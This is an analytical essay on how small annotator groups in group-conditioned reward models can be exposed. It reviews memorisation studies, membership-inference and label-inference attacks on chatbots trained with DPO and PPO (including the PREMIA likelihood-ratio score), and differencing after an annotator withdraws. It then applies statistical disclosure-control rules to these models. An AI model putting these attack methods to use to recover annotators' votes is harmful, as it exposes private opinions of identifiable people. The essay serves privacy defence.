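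The developer of a small group's model can avoid the approximation by retraining the model five times, leaving out a different person each time. Training involves some randomness, so the developer would need several runs with and without each person to distinguish that person's influence from chance. Verhoeven and colleagues based their measurements of memorisation in reward models on the same comparison.

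The developer can use a vote's influence to measure how strongly that vote affects what an attacker can see. A large influence doesn't by itself reveal the vote, because the attacker usually has only the finished model.

### Combining attributes can single people out

A developer who combines several attributes can unintentionally create groups with only one annotator. Suppose the company's 1,000 annotators state their religion (seven options), age band (six), gender (three) and region (five), which gives 630 possible combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about 205 annotators would be the only member of their group, and about 98% of all annotators would be in groups of five or fewer.

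Real populations are spread less evenly across combinations, so the risk falls mostly on people with rare ones. Someone whose combination occurs in 1% of the population would almost certainly share it with another annotator. If it occurs in one person in 10,000, the chance of being the only annotator with it is about 90%.

Existing datasets such as PRISM record enough detail about annotators for a developer to divide them into groups so small that one annotator could shape a group's model. Community Alignment also records political stance, so a developer could divide its annotators further.

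### When a group label works as a name

Orlikowski and colleagues tested how well language models can use such a label to predict individual ratings. Their five combined datasets contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people in the United States. In most of the datasets, the largest group of people with the same age, gender, race and education was small.

| Quality rated | Annotators | Ratings per annotator, on average | Largest group sharing all four attributes |
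|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 261 | 48 | 16 |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 50 | 17 |
| Politeness | 506 | 49 | 24 |
| Safety | 104 | 347 | 6 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 86 |

For each dataset, Orlikowski and colleagues trained their Llama 3 8B model on four kinds of input. One contained only the text, and the others added the annotator's four attributes, a unique ID number, or both. The researchers repeated each main experiment with 30 random seeds, which let them detect small differences between the inputs.

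They also split the data in two ways, to test whether the model could predict how annotators it had seen in training would rate new texts and how people it had never seen would rate. Attributes made a meaningful difference only for the familiar annotators. For them, ID numbers helped much more, and adding attributes to the IDs brought no substantial gain. A smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, covered only familiar annotators and two of the five qualities, and found the same advantage for IDs.

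To find where the gains from attributes came from, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people with a unique combination of attributes to people with the most common combinations. Attributes did not consistently or substantially improve predictions for the second group.

In every dataset but sentiment, Orlikowski and colleagues chose enough common attribute combinations to cover about as many annotators as the unique ones did. The published counts therefore suggest that roughly 16% to 20% of annotators in those four datasets were unique on just four attributes. In the much larger sentiment dataset, the share was under 6%.

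A label that applies to only one annotator lets the model connect all of that person's ratings. It can then learn the person's habits and apply them to texts the person never rated. Given a label such as "non-binary, 40 to 44, white, college degree", a group-conditioned reward model could therefore return one annotator's preferences as if they were a group's. Anyone who knew the annotator would have a good chance of recognising them from the label.

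Comparing familiar and unfamiliar annotators resembles the test for individual disclosure. The model's improvement depended on whether a particular person had contributed to its training data. If it had learned how a demographic group rates texts, it should also have done better on new members of that group. The resemblance is imperfect because the familiar and unfamiliar annotators were different people, and Orlikowski and colleagues did not remove one annotator and retrain.

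They also suggest that people with rare combinations may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. The test on unfamiliar people can't fully rule out this explanation, because a new annotator with a unique combination has no counterpart in the training data.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) gave each demographic group its own layer in a model that predicted 5,002 annotators' ratings of toxic comments. Each group layer had 590,592 parameters, including the one for the 23 non-binary annotators. The real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with random groups of similar sizes. This suggests that the model gained little from demographics as such, but the model also had a separate output layer for every annotator, so it could learn each annotator's rating habits without using the groups.

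These experiments show that a demographic label can become a personal identifier in a model built much like a reward model. The same would probably happen with votes, because the output layer is the same and the label identifies someone whenever only one annotator has it, but this is an inference. None of the experiments is a privacy attack, because nobody tried to recover a particular person's rating from a finished model.

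### Working out the label from other answers

Not recording demographics may not avoid the problem, because other information about annotators can partly replace them. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict annotators' demographics from their survey answers on matters such as which websites they used, whether they had seen toxic comments and what they thought of technology. The model guessed gender correctly 63% of the time, against 52% for always guessing the most common gender. It also did somewhat better than the equivalent baseline for political stance (48% against 40%) and education (57% against 52%).

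Race showed the biggest apparent improvement over always giving the most common answer, with 47% of guesses correct against 9%. That baseline is puzzling because it implies that no racial category made up more than about 9% of a North American sample, so the gender result is easier to trust. For LGBT status, only 38% of guesses were correct, far below the 81% baseline.

Guessed demographics helped predict annotators' toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Jaggi and colleagues' best model had an average error of 0.61 with true demographics, 0.66 with guessed ones and 0.69 with neither. They warn that seemingly harmless survey questions can reveal annotators' demographics.

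The guesses in the experiment came from survey answers, and including the text that an annotator was rating made them slightly worse, so the experiment doesn't show that votes alone would reveal a group. But a company that deletes the group labels and keeps the survey answers may still be able to restore some of the labels.

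## What attacks and memorisation studies have found

An attacker can't necessarily recover a vote just because it strongly influenced a reward model, and only experiments can show how much an attacker would learn. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a reward model, whether it serves one group or everyone. The closest evidence comes from a study of what reward models memorise and from attacks on chatbots trained with votes.

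### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues knew of no earlier study of memorisation in reward models. They measured it on PRISM and Community Alignment by comparing models trained on a preference pair with models trained without it. For example, if the models give the annotator's chosen answer an average 90% chance of winning when the pair is in their training data and 60% when it isn't, memorisation of that pair is 0.30. The models could have predicted the other 0.60 from other people's votes.

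Retraining a model for every pair would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained one model on each. They kept each annotator's votes together, including them in 20 subsets and leaving them out of the other five. This matters because a model that has seen 39 of someone's votes may guess the 40th from that person's habits. Splitting by pair would have counted such a guess as general knowledge about human preferences.

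Each subset left out a fifth of the annotators (about 280 people in PRISM), so the results show how well a model predicts someone's votes when trained without that person and many others. They do not isolate the effect of removing one person.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a small open language model, Llama 3.2 1B, and trained only 22.5 million add-on parameters, about 2% of the total. Earlier research they review found that models memorise less when trained this way than when all their parameters are adjusted. When they repeated the PRISM experiment with a model three times the size, memorisation rose slightly. A larger reward model with all its parameters trained would therefore probably memorise more. Even in the small model, there were more than 100,000 add-on parameters for each of the small group's 200 votes.

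Most pairs needed little memorisation, because the models predicted them well whether or not they had trained on them. To find out what distinguished the others, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict how much each pair was memorised from features of the answers, the conversation and the annotator. They then measured how much each type of feature changed the predictions on average.

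| Type of feature | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the answers | 0.45 | Same chatbot throughout |
| Strength of the preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity of the answers | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Annotator's attributes | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the models fitted strong preferences much better than weak ones when the pairs were in the training data, but predicted them hardly any better when the pairs were not. This is partly a product of the training method, which required a larger score gap when the annotator had placed the two answers further apart on the slider. Community Alignment has no slider, so the researchers estimated strength from how often other people chose the same answer, and found a similar pattern. If this pattern holds for small groups, the opinions that people hold most firmly would leave the clearest trace in the model.

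In PRISM, the subject of a conversation made little difference to how much the models memorised. They memorised conversations about values or controversial topics slightly less than conversations with no set subject. They memorised more when an annotator preferred an answer that wasn't in English. This fits the expectation that models memorise unusual choices more, although there were few such cases.

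### One recruitment wave stood out

The annotators' attributes had a modest effect in PRISM and a larger one in Community Alignment. Most of the effect in Community Alignment came from people with a secondary school education or less. The models predicted these people's votes much worse when the votes were not in the training data.

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for an explanation in what these annotators wrote, but found no difference from other annotators in English proficiency or topics. However, almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had used to reach people with less education. The reward models never received anyone's education level or recruitment wave, so they could only have picked up the difference from the prompts and votes.

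Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait, but another reading seems at least as likely. The group made up about 14% of the experiment's 770 English-speaking annotators, or roughly 110 people, and about four-fifths of them would have remained in any one training subset. If the models had learned what these people had in common, they should have predicted the votes of the members left out of training reasonably well. The drop suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the annotators they had seen, or that this group's votes were harder to predict and the models had to memorise them one by one. Either way, the experiment gives a reason to expect more individual memorisation in some groups than in others, even when a group has around 100 members.

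The small effect in PRISM is less reassuring than it looks. The simpler model used annotators' attributes, such as age and education, but not their identities. If the reward models had memorised everyone's personal habits to the same degree, attributes would have explained none of that memorisation. All the features together accounted for 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. Some of the rest may come from individual habits, but some is certainly noise, because the researchers had only five models trained without any given pair. They also found that memorisation varied more between one person's pairs than between people.

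### How many times the model sees each vote

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their models on the same votes for three complete passes, or epochs, although one would have given the most accurate models. By the end of the third, accuracy on unseen pairs had fallen from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorised the votes during the previous one.

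They made this choice in order to study memorisation, so a well-run commercial model might memorise less. At least one commercial developer trains its reward models for a single epoch because it found that they memorised heavily and that performance collapsed on a second pass. Performance declined much less in Verhoeven and colleagues' models, so the severity of the decline seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

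A single pass over the data therefore looks like good practice for accuracy, and it probably helps privacy too. It is harder to stop at one pass with a small group, because 200 votes at 16 votes per update give only about 13 updates. If the group model has barely changed after those updates, the developer has a reason to train on the same data again, and each extra pass gives the model another chance to memorise five people's votes.

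### Attacks on chatbots trained with votes

Memorisation becomes a leak when someone can detect it in the finished model. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested this on chatbots by trying to work out which preference pairs had been in the training data. They compared two ways of training a chatbot with votes:

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** is the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, in which the chatbot learns from a reward model's scores.
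- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** needs no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

The attack, which Feng and colleagues call PREMIA, compares the chatbot with a reference model, normally a copy from before the preference training. For each answer y to a prompt x, the attacker computes a likelihood ratio,

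ρ(y) = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

where π is the probability that the trained chatbot writes the answer and π₀ is the probability under the reference model. A ratio of 3 means that training made the answer three times as likely. The score for the whole pair is ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected). If training tripled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the pair scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, it scores 0.3. The attacker guesses that pairs with high scores were in the training data.

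Feng and colleagues report success as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the attack gives a random pair from the training data a higher score than a random pair from outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results on whole pairs for five of the seven models they tested.

| Chatbot | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
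|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, the attack usually ranked training pairs above other pairs after DPO, but did little better than chance after PPO. Using both answers worked better than using one. For Mistral 7B after DPO, AUROC was 0.80 with the chosen answer alone and 0.76 with the rejected answer alone. Older attacks that score one answer at a time, without comparing it to the model's earlier state, mostly scored below 0.6 on the same chatbots. The attacker doesn't need the exact reference model. Against OpenLLaMA 7B, the smaller 3B model worked almost as well as a reference, with an AUROC of 0.88.

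For the larger models, the results were much lower on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The preferred text in this dataset is always the more positive one, and Mistral 7B identified it more than 90% of the time after a fifth of an epoch. A model can learn such a simple rule with little memorisation of individual pairs. The task was harder for the smallest GPT-2 model, which leaked more.

This difference matters for group-conditioned reward models because no simple rule predicts whether a grieving person's question calls for religious or secular comfort. Votes on such questions are probably closer to the Stack Exchange data than to IMDB. Still, the attack detected pairs rather than people, and neither dataset contains an individual annotator's opinion. On Stack Exchange, the preferred answer is the one with more votes from the site's users, and on IMDB, the tone of the text determines the preference.

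The training settings may also have exaggerated the leak. Feng and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times the rate they used for PPO. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. A chatbot trained with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs would probably leak less, so 0.93 isn't a typical figure for DPO.

### Why reinforcement learning may shield the votes

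Under PPO, the chatbot learns only from the reward model's scores of answers it writes itself, not from the two answers in a pair or the vote between them. Whatever the reward model has memorised about a pair can reach the chatbot only if the chatbot writes something similar, and then only as a single number. Feng and colleagues give much the same explanation and support it with a proof, under simplified conditions, that DPO should leak at least as much as PPO.

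The experiment does not establish how strong this protection is, because the paper doesn't specify which votes were used to train the reward model for PPO. If that reward model was trained on different votes, the PPO chatbot contained no information about the pairs under attack, and the AUROC was bound to be near 0.5. A fair test would train the reward model and the DPO chatbot on the same votes.

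PPO did not appear to reduce quality. On Stack Exchange, Mistral 7B's average reward was −0.77 after PPO and −1.04 after DPO, compared with −1.95 before either. But these scores came from the reward model, and PPO trains a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, so the comparison favours PPO.

Reinforcement learning also protects the text of a conversation less than the vote. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models can be made to reproduce data from the later stages of their training, including reinforcement learning. It estimates, in a figure described as conservative, that even approximate text matching would undercount this data by a factor of about ten, because it misses many copies that differ trivially. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies found memorised data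 persisting through RLHF.

Reinforcement learning can make a language model leak more of the private data it memorised earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used it to train three language models on facts that contained no personal information. Afterwards, the models gave out more of the email addresses they had already memorised, and the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, leaked the most. The rewards came from checking facts, not from a reward model, so the result is not direct evidence about leakage of votes. It is relevant to data like PRISM's, where participants wrote about personal subjects in their own words. If a developer uses those conversations in an earlier stage of training, they can't rely on later reinforcement learning to keep the model from revealing them.

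### The DPO results are closer to a reward model

Although PPO uses a reward model, the PPO results are reassuring only about attacks by the chatbot's users. Feng and colleagues did not attack the reward model itself, which is trained on the annotators' votes. The protection seen with PPO does not extend to attacks by a colleague who can query the reward model for the small group's scores.

The DPO results are a better guide to what that colleague might find. DPO minimises the same loss as a reward model, on the same kind of pairs, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio ρ. A DPO chatbot therefore has a built-in reward model. PREMIA's pair score roughly tracks the gap between the two rewards in a pair, but it subtracts the ratios instead of their logarithms.

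This makes a successful attack on a conventional reward model plausible but does not show that one would work, because the two kinds of model may memorise differently. A conventional reward model gives a whole answer one score, while a DPO chatbot assigns a probability to every word. Verhoeven and colleagues list DPO-trained reward models as future work.

### Guessing the vote when the pair is known

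PREMIA also tests membership inference, which is a slightly different risk from the one an annotator would ask about. To compute the pair's score, the attacker has to know which answer the annotator chose, and learns only whether the pair was in the training data. A colleague of the five annotators is more likely to know the pair and want to find out which answer an annotator chose.

Jiang and colleagues tested that kind of attack, label inference, on chatbots trained with DPO. Their attacker computes the log-likelihood ratio for each answer and guesses that the annotator chose the answer with the higher ratio, which is the one the chatbot's built-in reward model scores higher.

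Some correct guesses reveal nothing about the annotator, because anyone might have predicted the vote. To allow for this, Jiang and colleagues first subtract the success rate of guessing with the original model, which had not trained on the votes. They then subtract the improvement over the original model on pairs outside the training data, which reflects what the chatbot learned about preferences in general. The result is the extra success on votes the chatbot had seen.

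| Dataset | Preference pairs | Extra success on training votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 161,000 | 9.8 percentage points |
| TL;DR | 92,000 | 7.4 percentage points |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 | 9.6 percentage points |

For versions of DPO that protect each vote with differential privacy, the extra success was at most 1.2 points.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with annotators on 65% of new pairs, and its original model did equally well on new and training pairs. Ten extra points of agreement on the training pairs would then let an attacker guess 75% of the training votes correctly. For an annotator who cast 40 votes, the attacker would get 30 right instead of 26. The leak is real but modest, because the attacker wouldn't know which four correct guesses were the extra ones.

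It probably also underestimates what a determined attacker could do. Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as a lower-bound sanity check. They trained for one epoch, with a learning rate a thousand times smaller than Feng and colleagues used for DPO, and their datasets were hundreds of times larger than a small group's. If such light training leaves a measurable trace, several epochs on 200 votes should leave a larger one.

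### Does less data mean more leakage?

None of these experiments varied the number of people behind the votes, or trained on data from as few as five. The nearest thing to direct support is a theorem. Feng and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strongly a model that overfits gives away one of its n training examples, and conclude that smaller datasets carry a higher risk. In the bound, the size of the dataset appears only in the term

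log(1 − (1 − 1/(nα))ⁿ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the further training drives down the loss.

The term falls as n grows, but very slowly. With α = 0.5, it is −0.144 for the small group's 200 votes and −0.145 for the large group's 20,000, a difference too small to matter to an attacker in practice. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent, and 40 votes from the same person are not. It therefore can't support the claim that small groups are at special risk. A much stronger reason to expect that risk is that one member of the small group has about 100 times the influence of one member of the large group.

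Feng and colleagues' results show that leakage depends on more than dataset size. They trained on 80,000 pairs from Stack Exchange and 20,000 from IMDB, and the Stack Exchange data leaked far more because its preferences were harder to learn.

### From a pair to a person

An attacker can combine evidence from many of a person's votes to test whether that person took part. User inference attacks use this idea to test for a person's whole contribution instead of a single record. The attacker may not need the training records, since other examples of the person's writing or choices can show the same habits.

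An attack that barely works on single votes can become useful when its scores are combined across many votes by the same person. Suppose an attacker knows 40 of a person's votes, and the attack has an AUROC of 0.52 on each, the level Feng and colleagues found for PPO. If the 40 scores are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging them raises the AUROC for the person to 0.62. If the AUROC on each vote is 0.55, averaging raises it to 0.79. Real votes by one person overlap in what they reveal, so the gain would be smaller. The 0.52 may also reflect a quirk of the data instead of a real signal, in which case averaging would amplify the quirk.

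A user inference attack on a group-conditioned reward model would mistake some non-members for members if it relied on people's habits alone. The model is meant to learn the group's tastes, so a Buddhist who never voted may look much like one who did. Evidence from the exact pairs a person judged is more reliable, because a like-minded outsider never judged them.

### Applying the methods to five annotators

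What each method could reveal about a small group depends on how many members judged each pair. If everyone judged the same pairs, as in the invented example, an attacker who knows that a pair was in the training data learns nothing about any one member. The attacker does learn that a particular person took part if each pair had a single judge, as is normal in PRISM.

| Method | One judge per pair | All five judge every pair |
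|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a fifth of all annotators, as Verhoeven and colleagues did | How much the model memorised that person's votes, mixed with the effect of losing many other people | The same, and often with some of the group still in the training data |
| Testing whether a pair was in the training data, as Feng and colleagues did | Whether that person took part | Nothing about one member |
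| Guessing the chosen answer, as Jiang and colleagues did | That person's vote | The majority's choice, and everyone's vote if the attacker can tell that the group was unanimous |
| User inference | Whether that person took part, with like-minded outsiders as false alarms | The same |

A good average can also hide a badly exposed group. Suppose the company tests for membership across all 1,000 of its annotators, and an attacker identifies the five members of the small group every time but does no better than chance on the other 995. The overall AUROC would be 0.5025, which looks like a pass. All the attack results above are averages over thousands of pairs, so the models could have completely memorised a few people's votes even where the figure is near 0.5.

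## Applying the disclosure-control rules of official statistics

Statistical offices regularly publish figures about small groups, and they use disclosure-control rules to decide what is safe to release before anyone attacks it. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a UK course for people who work with confidential data, teaches researchers to check tables of counts for low numbers, results that someone could subtract from one another, and groups whose members all gave the same answer. All of these can occur in a group-conditioned reward model. But statisticians wrote most of the rules for tables, so applying them to a reward model's scores is an inference.

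### Finding the cells in a reward model

A cell is a single number in a table. In a table of votes, each group could have a row, with columns for answers A and B. If four members of the small group chose A and one chose B, the cells contain 4 and 1, and the row total is 5. A reward model doesn't display these counts, but a score gap that closely fits the votes is equivalent to a percentage. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) treats percentages as equivalent to the counts behind them, because readers can usually find the total elsewhere.

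A developer can apply a minimum count to the row total, which is the group size, or to each cell. The second option is much stricter. If every cell must have at least three people, a group of five fails on every pair, because five votes can't include three for each answer. If the minimum is ten, a group must have at least 20 members, or about 50 if 80% of them typically agree.

The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for UK government statisticians, describes a very similar case. An example table shows that 20% of unemployed men aged 65 and over had recently seen a doctor and that this figure is based on five men, so a reader can work out that exactly one had. The guidance recommends withholding the 20% and rounding the five to ten. Another option is to keep the percentage and remove the number of men, but then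 readers can't see how little evidence there is. A developer who publishes group sizes alongside a reward model faces the same choice, since users need the sizes to judge the scores, but attackers also need them to convert scores into votes.

The rules must count people, not votes. Ritchie warns that a cell may seem to contain several units when one respondent controls them all, as when four doctors' surgeries are run by the same organisation and so count as one. By the same reasoning, the small group's 200 votes count as five observations, and possibly fewer if some of the annotators belong to the same family.

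### How many people are enough

The minimum depends on the organisation and on what it publishes.

| Where it applies | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK survey tables, if nobody outside knows who took part | 2 people | In a small sample, an outsider is unlikely to identify more than one person correctly |
| UK survey tables, if someone may know who took part | 3 people | A respondent is assumed to recognise at most one other |
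| UK business statistics | 5 returns | Required by the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 |
| Most organisations that check research results | 5 or 10 observations | A margin for error, and protection against differencing |

The first two minimums come from the Government Analysis Function's survey guidance, the legal minimum for businesses from its *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), and the last row from Ritchie's guide.

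According to Ritchie, three is the only minimum number of respondents with a clear statistical justification. A total based on one person reveals that person's answer, and if there are two, each can subtract their own answer from the total to learn the other's. Three are safe as long as no two of them compare answers. The Government Analysis Function cautions that this reasoning may fail when respondents know each other, such as pupils who filled in a questionnaire in the same room. It also suggests a higher minimum for small populations defined by an easily identifiable trait, such as religion, ethnic group or country of birth. Both points would apply to annotators recruited through a single place of worship.

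The usual minimum of ten has a weaker basis. Ritchie (2022) traces it to a team at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. The team analysed randomly generated data and found that opportunities for differencing fell very quickly once the minimum rose above five or six. Ten seemed very safe, and researchers accepted it. The analysis has since been lost, and it covered research outputs rather than models with millions of parameters.

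A minimum group size of ten would allow a model for PRISM's 12 Buddhists but not for its 8 Indigenous participants. A minimum of ten people per answer would rule out both models, because 12 people can't supply ten votes for each of two answers.

### Cut-offs chosen for accuracy

Alignment researchers also set minimum counts, but usually to get reliable results. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used answers from US surveys to train chatbots to match the opinions of 13 demographic groups. They included a question in a group's training data only if more than 30 members of the group had answered it, so that the group's most common answer was based on a usable sample.

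A group of 31 passes every minimum in the table above if the developer counts members, but does much worse if the developer counts the members who chose each answer. If each member independently had an 80% chance of choosing A, only about 3 of 40 pairs would have at least ten votes for each answer.

Zhao and colleagues also dropped questions on which every group had the same most common answer, because these couldn't distinguish the groups. This filter can keep questions on which one group is unanimous. For example, a question would stay if all 31 members of one group chose A and most members of another chose B.

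The two kinds of cut-off can also diverge over time. A better training method might give accurate results with ten respondents, so the developer could lower a cut-off meant for accuracy, even though those respondents would be no harder to expose than before.

### When one person supplies most of the votes

One or two people can largely determine a result that appears to come from many, which statisticians call dominance. Ritchie gives the example of average earnings in a small village where one resident is a Premiership footballer.

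A common test is the p% rule. The checker subtracts the m largest contributions from the total and requires the remainder to be at least p% of the largest contribution. The Government Analysis Function gives 10% to 20% as typical values of p, and 2 or 3 for m. The second-largest contributor can subtract their own figure from the total, which leaves the largest contribution plus the remainder. If the remainder is small, the result is a close estimate of the largest contribution.

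The rule applies directly when annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. Suppose the five members of the small group use a slider, and their preferences for A are 90, 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the member who entered 5 learns from the model that the average is 20, they can calculate that the other four entries add up to 95, which is within 6% of the largest entry, 90. Subtracting the two largest contributions from the total leaves 5, which is less than 10% of 90, so the group fails the rule.

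The p% rule works badly for numbers of votes. Suppose one member casts 120 of a group's 200 votes and the others cast 20 each. Subtracting the two largest contributions leaves 60 votes, which easily exceeds 10% of 120, so the group passes even though one person supplied most of the data. The rule protects the size of a person's contribution, but here the person's choice of answers needs protecting. *Producing Safe Tables*, part of the manual for the disclosure-control software τ-Argus, describes dominance and p% rules as useless for tables of counts.

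Another dominance test, the (n, k) rule, may apply better to reward models. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists it among the rules used by Ireland's statistics office. A result is unsafe under this rule if its n largest contributors supply more than k% of the total. If we take n = 1 and k = 50 for illustration, the group would fail because of the member with 60% of the votes. Retraining without that person is still a better test of their influence.

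### Why k-anonymity fails when a group agrees

k-anonymity requires at least k records to have the same combination of attributes. For a reward model, this would mean that every label the model accepts must fit at least k annotators. The small group satisfies the rule for k = 5. Someone who obtained its five rows of votes, each with the same group label, couldn't use the label to tell whose row was whose.

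k-anonymity hides which record belongs to a person, but not what the records have in common. If all five members of a group chose A, an attacker learns each member's answer without knowing whose record is whose. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires different answers within each group. When there are only two possible answers, one dissenter satisfies its simplest form, and in a group of five that dissenter learns how the other four voted.

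Ritchie uses the term "class disclosure" for the problem of unanimous groups. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, the EDPB describes a case in which a manager receives only the number of team members who chose each answer in a staff survey. If everyone took part and nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5, the manager learns that every member of the team is critical of it. The EDPB concludes that the totals relate to each member individually.

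The UK guidance on survey tables is less strict on unanimity, because a small sample doesn't show what everyone in the population thinks. This is compatible with the EDPB's position, because the UK guidance assumes the reader doesn't know who took part, while the EDPB's manager does.

Unanimity reveals nothing new when checkers would expect everyone to give the same answer, so Ritchie lets them ignore it. For example, they could ignore a finding that none of a hospital's patients over 80 has a living parent. Similarly, a developer could ignore five annotators all choosing the correct sum of a column of numbers, but not all five choosing a response that offers religious comfort.

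### Withholding a group's scores

If a cell is unsafe, an office can leave it blank, which is called primary suppression. It may then have to blank other cells so that readers can't recover the missing number by subtraction, which is called secondary suppression. The UK guidance recommends trying to merge categories before suppressing anything.

Suppose a company has votes from 12 Buddhist annotators, 7 of them women and 5 of them men. It withholds the men's model but releases one for the women and one for all 12. For one pair of responses, the scores imply that 8 of the 12 annotators chose response A, including 4 of the women, so 4 of the 5 men must have chosen it too. To protect the men, the company must also withhold the women's model or the combined one.

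Subtraction is less of a threat when the groups are large. Suppose the company in the invented example withholds the small group's model but releases a model based on all 1,000 annotators and models covering the other 995. If these were tables of votes, an attacker could subtract the 995 people's votes from the total to get the small group's. With reward models, the attacker would have to measure the overall score gap very precisely, because one vote changes it by only about 0.004, which ordinary training error would hide.

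Deciding which extra cells to suppress is difficult in large tables. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that finding the set that protects every sensitive cell and loses the least information is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Two-way tables are easier to audit, but groups defined by religion, age, gender and region form a four-way table.

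Ritchie doesn't generally recommend secondary suppression for research, partly because it works best when the set of tables is limited and predictable. A company that releases a fixed list of group models might meet that condition, but one whose model accepts any combination of attributes probably doesn't.

The model's design also determines what withholding involves. If each group has a separate model, the company can choose not to release the small group's model. If a single model takes the group label as input, the company would have to train it without the small group's label, because anyone who has the weights could still enter a label that had only been removed from a menu.

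Suppression can also remove so much of a table that the rest is no longer useful. The Government Analysis Function advises producers to consider not supplying a table if they would have to suppress more than 60% of it. In PRISM, withholding every combination of ethnicity and location with five or fewer people would remove 16 of the 38 combinations, or 42%.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding hides individuals only if the rounding step is larger than one person's effect. In the large group, one vote changes a share by 0.2 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole percent hides it. In a group of five, one vote changes a share by 20 points, so rounding to the nearest 10% would change nothing.

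Even very coarse rounding offers a group of five little protection. If the company rounded shares to the nearest 50%, four and five votes for A would both appear as 100%. Someone who knew the members' names would still learn that each member was at least 80% likely to have chosen A.

The UK guidance recommends rounding the number of survey respondents to the nearest ten rather than the nearest five, because a zero produced by rounding to the nearest five would show that the real number was 0, 1 or 2. For the small group of five, rounding to the nearest ten would turn counts from zero to four into 0 and a count of five into 10, so the answers shown as 10 would be exactly those that every member had chosen.

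### When someone leaves the group

Differencing means comparing two releases that differ by one or a few people. Ritchie describes a village where the mean earnings of 16 people are £49,125. A researcher leaves out the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the remaining 15. A reader can calculate from these two figures that the missing person earned £300,000.

A reward model can allow the same calculation after an annotator withdraws. Suppose a group has six members, four of whom chose A on a particular pair. One member asks the company to delete their data, and the company retrains the model. If the scores now show that three of five chose A, the person who left must have chosen A.

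| Model | Members who chose A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 4 of 6 | 0.69 |
| Afterwards, if the person chose A | 3 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Afterwards, if the person chose B | 4 of 5 | 1.39 |

Both models meet a minimum group size of three or five. The attacker needs both sets of scores and must know who left, but doesn't need an exact fit, because A's lead shrinks if that person chose A and grows if they chose B. If everyone judged the same 40 pairs, the attacker could repeat the comparison for each pair and reconstruct most of that person's votes.

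Training randomness makes this harder, but the two possible outcomes in this group differ by 0.98, so only a large amount of randomness would hide which one occurred. If one person left the group of 500, the outcomes would differ by only about 0.008.

The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend much the same comparison as a test of anonymity. An organisation can check whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing results produced with and without that person's records. After a withdrawal, anyone who saved the earlier scores can make the same comparison.

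A request for deletion can therefore reveal the votes it was meant to remove. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue that each retrained model is a new release that needs its own assessment. They also cite experiments in which removing the most exposed records left other people's records more exposed than before. A company could wait until several people have joined or left before it retrains, so that the scores show only their combined effect. But a person who has asked for deletion might have to wait longer, and the law may not allow much delay.

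### Groups inside other groups

Differencing also works without anyone leaving, when a company releases scores for two groups at the same time and one group contains almost everyone in the other.

The EDPB gives the example of a company that pays its six engineers a total of €550,000 a year. Five of them form a team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone who knows both totals and who is on the team can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The same applies to a reward model with one label for "Buddhist", which covers six annotators, and another for "Buddhist, under 60", which covers five of them. If four of the six chose A, including three of the five under 60, then the one Buddhist aged 60 or over chose A.

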